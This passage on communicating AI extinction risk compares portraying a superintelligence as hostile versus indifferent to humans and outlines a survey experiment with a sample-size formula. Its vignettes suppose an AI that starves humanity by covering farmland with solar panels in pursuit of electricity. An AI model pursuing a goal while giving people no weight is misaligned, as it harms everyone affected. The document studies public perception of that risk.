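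Abstraction is the framing's best-supported drawback, though the evidence is indirect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction messages did badly and the story with an identifiable victim did well. But a story about an indifferent AI can be concrete too. A family that starves because machines have covered their fields with solar panels is as easy to picture as a family hunted by robots. The abstraction may come from the paperclip and strawberry examples, which communicators could drop without changing the claim.

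The lack of a villain is a supposed drawback of the framing. In both the Quinnipiac poll and the AI Impacts survey, people seem to respond more to dangers that involve human wrongdoing. A story about an indifferent AI can still include the company that built it despite warnings, and listeners who want someone to blame may prefer a company to a machine, though no experiment has tested this.

The framing would do the most harm if it led people to think that an indifferent AI would leave them alone, which is the opposite of what it is meant to convey. Koçak and colleagues show that some well-informed people do think this, but not that the framing causes the belief. Communicators can reduce the risk by always explaining what the AI would take or destroy, as Hawking did with his example of the flooded anthill.

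### An experiment that would settle the matter

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes a hostile AI to one group of people and an indifferent AI to a similar group. It also appears that nobody has tested whether the comparison with ants helps people understand the danger, though both studies would be fairly easy to do.

Researchers could write a short story in which an AI covers the world's farmland with solar panels and everyone starves. In the hostile version the AI wants people dead, while in the indifferent version it wants electricity and gives people no weight. Everything else would stay the same, as the insecure code did in Betley and colleagues' experiment. To separate the effect of the motive from the effect of abstraction, each version would come in two forms, one that follows a single family and one that describes the events in general terms. A control group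 would read about AI and music.

Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction and say how believable or silly the story seemed. To detect false comfort, the researchers would ask whether an AI with no feelings about people would leave people alone. They would also offer participants a real petition to sign, since people who say they are worried often do nothing.

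Then everyone would read Pinker's argument that machines have no drive to dominate, and answer the main questions again. A second survey a month later would show which changes in their answers had lasted.

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If d is that difference in standard deviations, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it is

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

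Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people for each motive, or 785 for each of the four stories. A control group of 785 would bring the total to about 3,900, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. With 45 readers per argument, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, far larger than most effects of a single text. Testing whether a vivid story helps the indifferent version more than the hostile one would take about four times as many readers across the four stories.

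To test the ant comparison, the researchers could add a group that reads the indifferent story with Hawking's anthill at the end. Comparisons sometimes backfire. A well-known 2023 statement ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that some people may have rejected it because they did not find the comparison credible. People might similarly dislike being compared to ants, or might remember that ants are doing well despite human indifference.

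If the hostile story alarms people more at first but they change their minds after reading Pinker, communicators would have a practical reason to prefer the indifferent story, in addition to its accuracy. If readers of the indifferent story more often conclude that the AI would leave them alone, that framing is doing harm and needs a fuller explanation. If the two stories produce almost the same answers, as the two kinds of wording did for Hou and colleagues, communicators lose nothing by using the more accurate one.
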